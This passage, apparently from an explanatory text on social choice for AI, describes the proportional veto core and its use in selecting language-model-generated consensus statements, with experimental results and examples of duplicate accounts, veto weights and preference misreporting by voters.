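Chaudhury and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that the definition would work with any finite measure of the set of models, not just volume, so someone has to choose one. They chose a practical measure for their own algorithm, which collects a limited set of candidate models close to the one that ordinary averaging produces. Participants remove their least favourite candidates in turn, and the algorithm picks the remaining one with the highest total utility. In a test with 100 participants whose data were fairly similar, everyone preferred the chosen model to at least 95 per cent of the candidates,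 compared with 88 per cent for the averaged model. But the algorithm had generated nearly all of the candidates, so these percentages do not measure how the model ranks among all possible models.

### Statements written by language models

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) uses the proportional veto core to choose a statement that represents common ground in a group. A language model can write an almost unlimited number of statements, so the paper measures a set of statements by the probability that the model produces one of them. A coalition of *s* of the group's *n* people blocks a statement if they all prefer every statement in some set to it, and that set has a probability of more than 1 − *s*/*n* + ε.

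Their algorithm generates a batch of statements, then repeatedly picks a person at random and removes that person's least favourite statement, until one is left. The number of statements needed for a given level of accuracy does not depend on the number of people. It grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε², and Chooi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. With ε at 0.1 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, their formula requires about 10,800 statements. People could not compare that many, so the group would need a smaller batch or models that predict people's answers. Simpler ballots might also help. Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong (2025), in *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots*, adapt the principle to ballots on which people only mark the options they approve of.

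Chooi and colleagues compare their method with the Habermas machine, an AI system that drafts statements from people's opinions and chooses one with the Schulze voting rule. This rule ignores exact copies of an option, so it would avoid the problem with listing the same action twice. But they argue that ignoring copies can be harmful. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If people see the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze rule picks it. Under the proportional veto core, the minority can block the insult, because they prefer the other 99 per cent of the statements.

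This protection works only if the model writes a reasonable mix of statements. Suppose 60 per cent of people are progressive, 40 per cent are conservative, and everyone prefers any statement from their own side to any from the other. If 70 per cent of the model's statements are conservative, conservatives can block every progressive statement, because to block a statement they need to prefer only 60 per cent of the statements to it. If 70 per cent are progressive, progressives can block every conservative statement. The company that trains the model could therefore decide which side's statement wins without changing anyone's vetoes.

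Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that people must broadly accept the mix. They suggest using a model that is politically moderate, or picking people at random and generating a statement from each one's point of view. They also consider making a statement more likely when people get more utility from it, with each person's utilities adding up to 1. This would bring back a common scale, since a statement's probability would depend on its total utility across people.

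The researchers tested the approach on six political topics, with 100 simulated people and 100 statements per topic. Each method for choosing a statement used only 20 people's rankings of 20 statements. They then calculated each chosen statement's critical ε, the smallest ε at which it belongs to the proportional veto core for the full set. A critical ε of 0.28 could mean, for example, that 64 per cent of people all prefer the same 64 per cent of statements to the chosen one.

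On abortion, the average critical ε was 0.0008 for veto by consumption, 0.0075 for the Borda count, 0.0108 for the Schulze rule and 0.0865 for plurality voting. The researchers also asked a GPT model to write a new statement, and repeated the test with only conservative people.

| Method, for statements on abortion | Mixed population | Conservatives only |
|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
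| GPT, knowing only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
| GPT, with descriptions of 20 people | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| Random choice from the 100 statements | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

We should expect veto by consumption to do well, because it is designed to find statements in the core and the experiment measures distance from the core. The results for conservatives are more informative. A language model's own idea of common ground worked for a mixed population but not for a group with different views, even when the model received descriptions of its members. However, another language model simulated all the voters, so the experiment does not show how real conservatives would rank the statements.

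Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, choose a lottery over statements instead. They derive each person's rewards from a language model that represents that person, then maximise the product of expected rewards. The resulting lottery is in a core where each group's power to object is proportional to its size. As with CoreFed, the result can depend on where the zero of each person's reward scale is set.

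### Who gets a veto

The proportional veto core best suits people who have equal claims to an AI and cannot easily leave. It always contains at least one option, and it lets a large minority rule out the options it likes least. Before using it, the group has to agree on who counts as a principal, how to measure the options, and how to choose among those that remain.

Counting principals is hard when they are users of an online service. Suppose Dana opens a second account and the system treats it as another person with the same ranking of policies *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. One person among four has ⌈4/4⌉ − 1 = 0 vetoes over four policies, so Fay can no longer block *a*, Dana's favourite. The core grows from *b* and *c* to *a*, *b* and *c*. If the system does not count Fay, the core is *a* and *b*. To avoid counting anyone twice, the service would have to verify that each account belongs to a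 different person.

Designers could also give some principals more veto power than others. The 2022 paper on federated learning includes a version of its core that weights each participant, and suggests basing the weights on how much data each contributes. A company might give more power to users who pay more, while a public service might give every resident the same power. Neither choice follows from the rankings, so the organisation that runs the AI would have to justify the weights on other grounds, as with any system of rights used instead of comparing utilities.

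Equal vetoes can also fail to protect someone who has far more at stake than others. Suppose Dana, Eli and Fay choose from ten policies, eight of which would cut the power to Dana's heart monitor. Each person can veto ⌈10/3⌉ − 1 = 3 policies, so Dana cannot rule out all eight by herself. Under the ordinary core, if she had the right to keep the status quo, she could block all eight.

As with the ordinary core, people can sometimes gain by misreporting their rankings. In the example with four policies, Dana and Eli both rank *d* last, so only one of them needs to block it. If Dana claims that *c* is her worst policy, she blocks *c* while Eli still blocks *d*, and only *b* remains. She prefers *b* to *c*, so she benefits from ruling out *c*, which could otherwise have been chosen. Alamdari and colleagues think manipulation would be harder if the AI learned people's preferences from their behaviour,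 because Dana would have to keep acting as if she disliked *c*. A system that asks people to rank the options would not have this protection.
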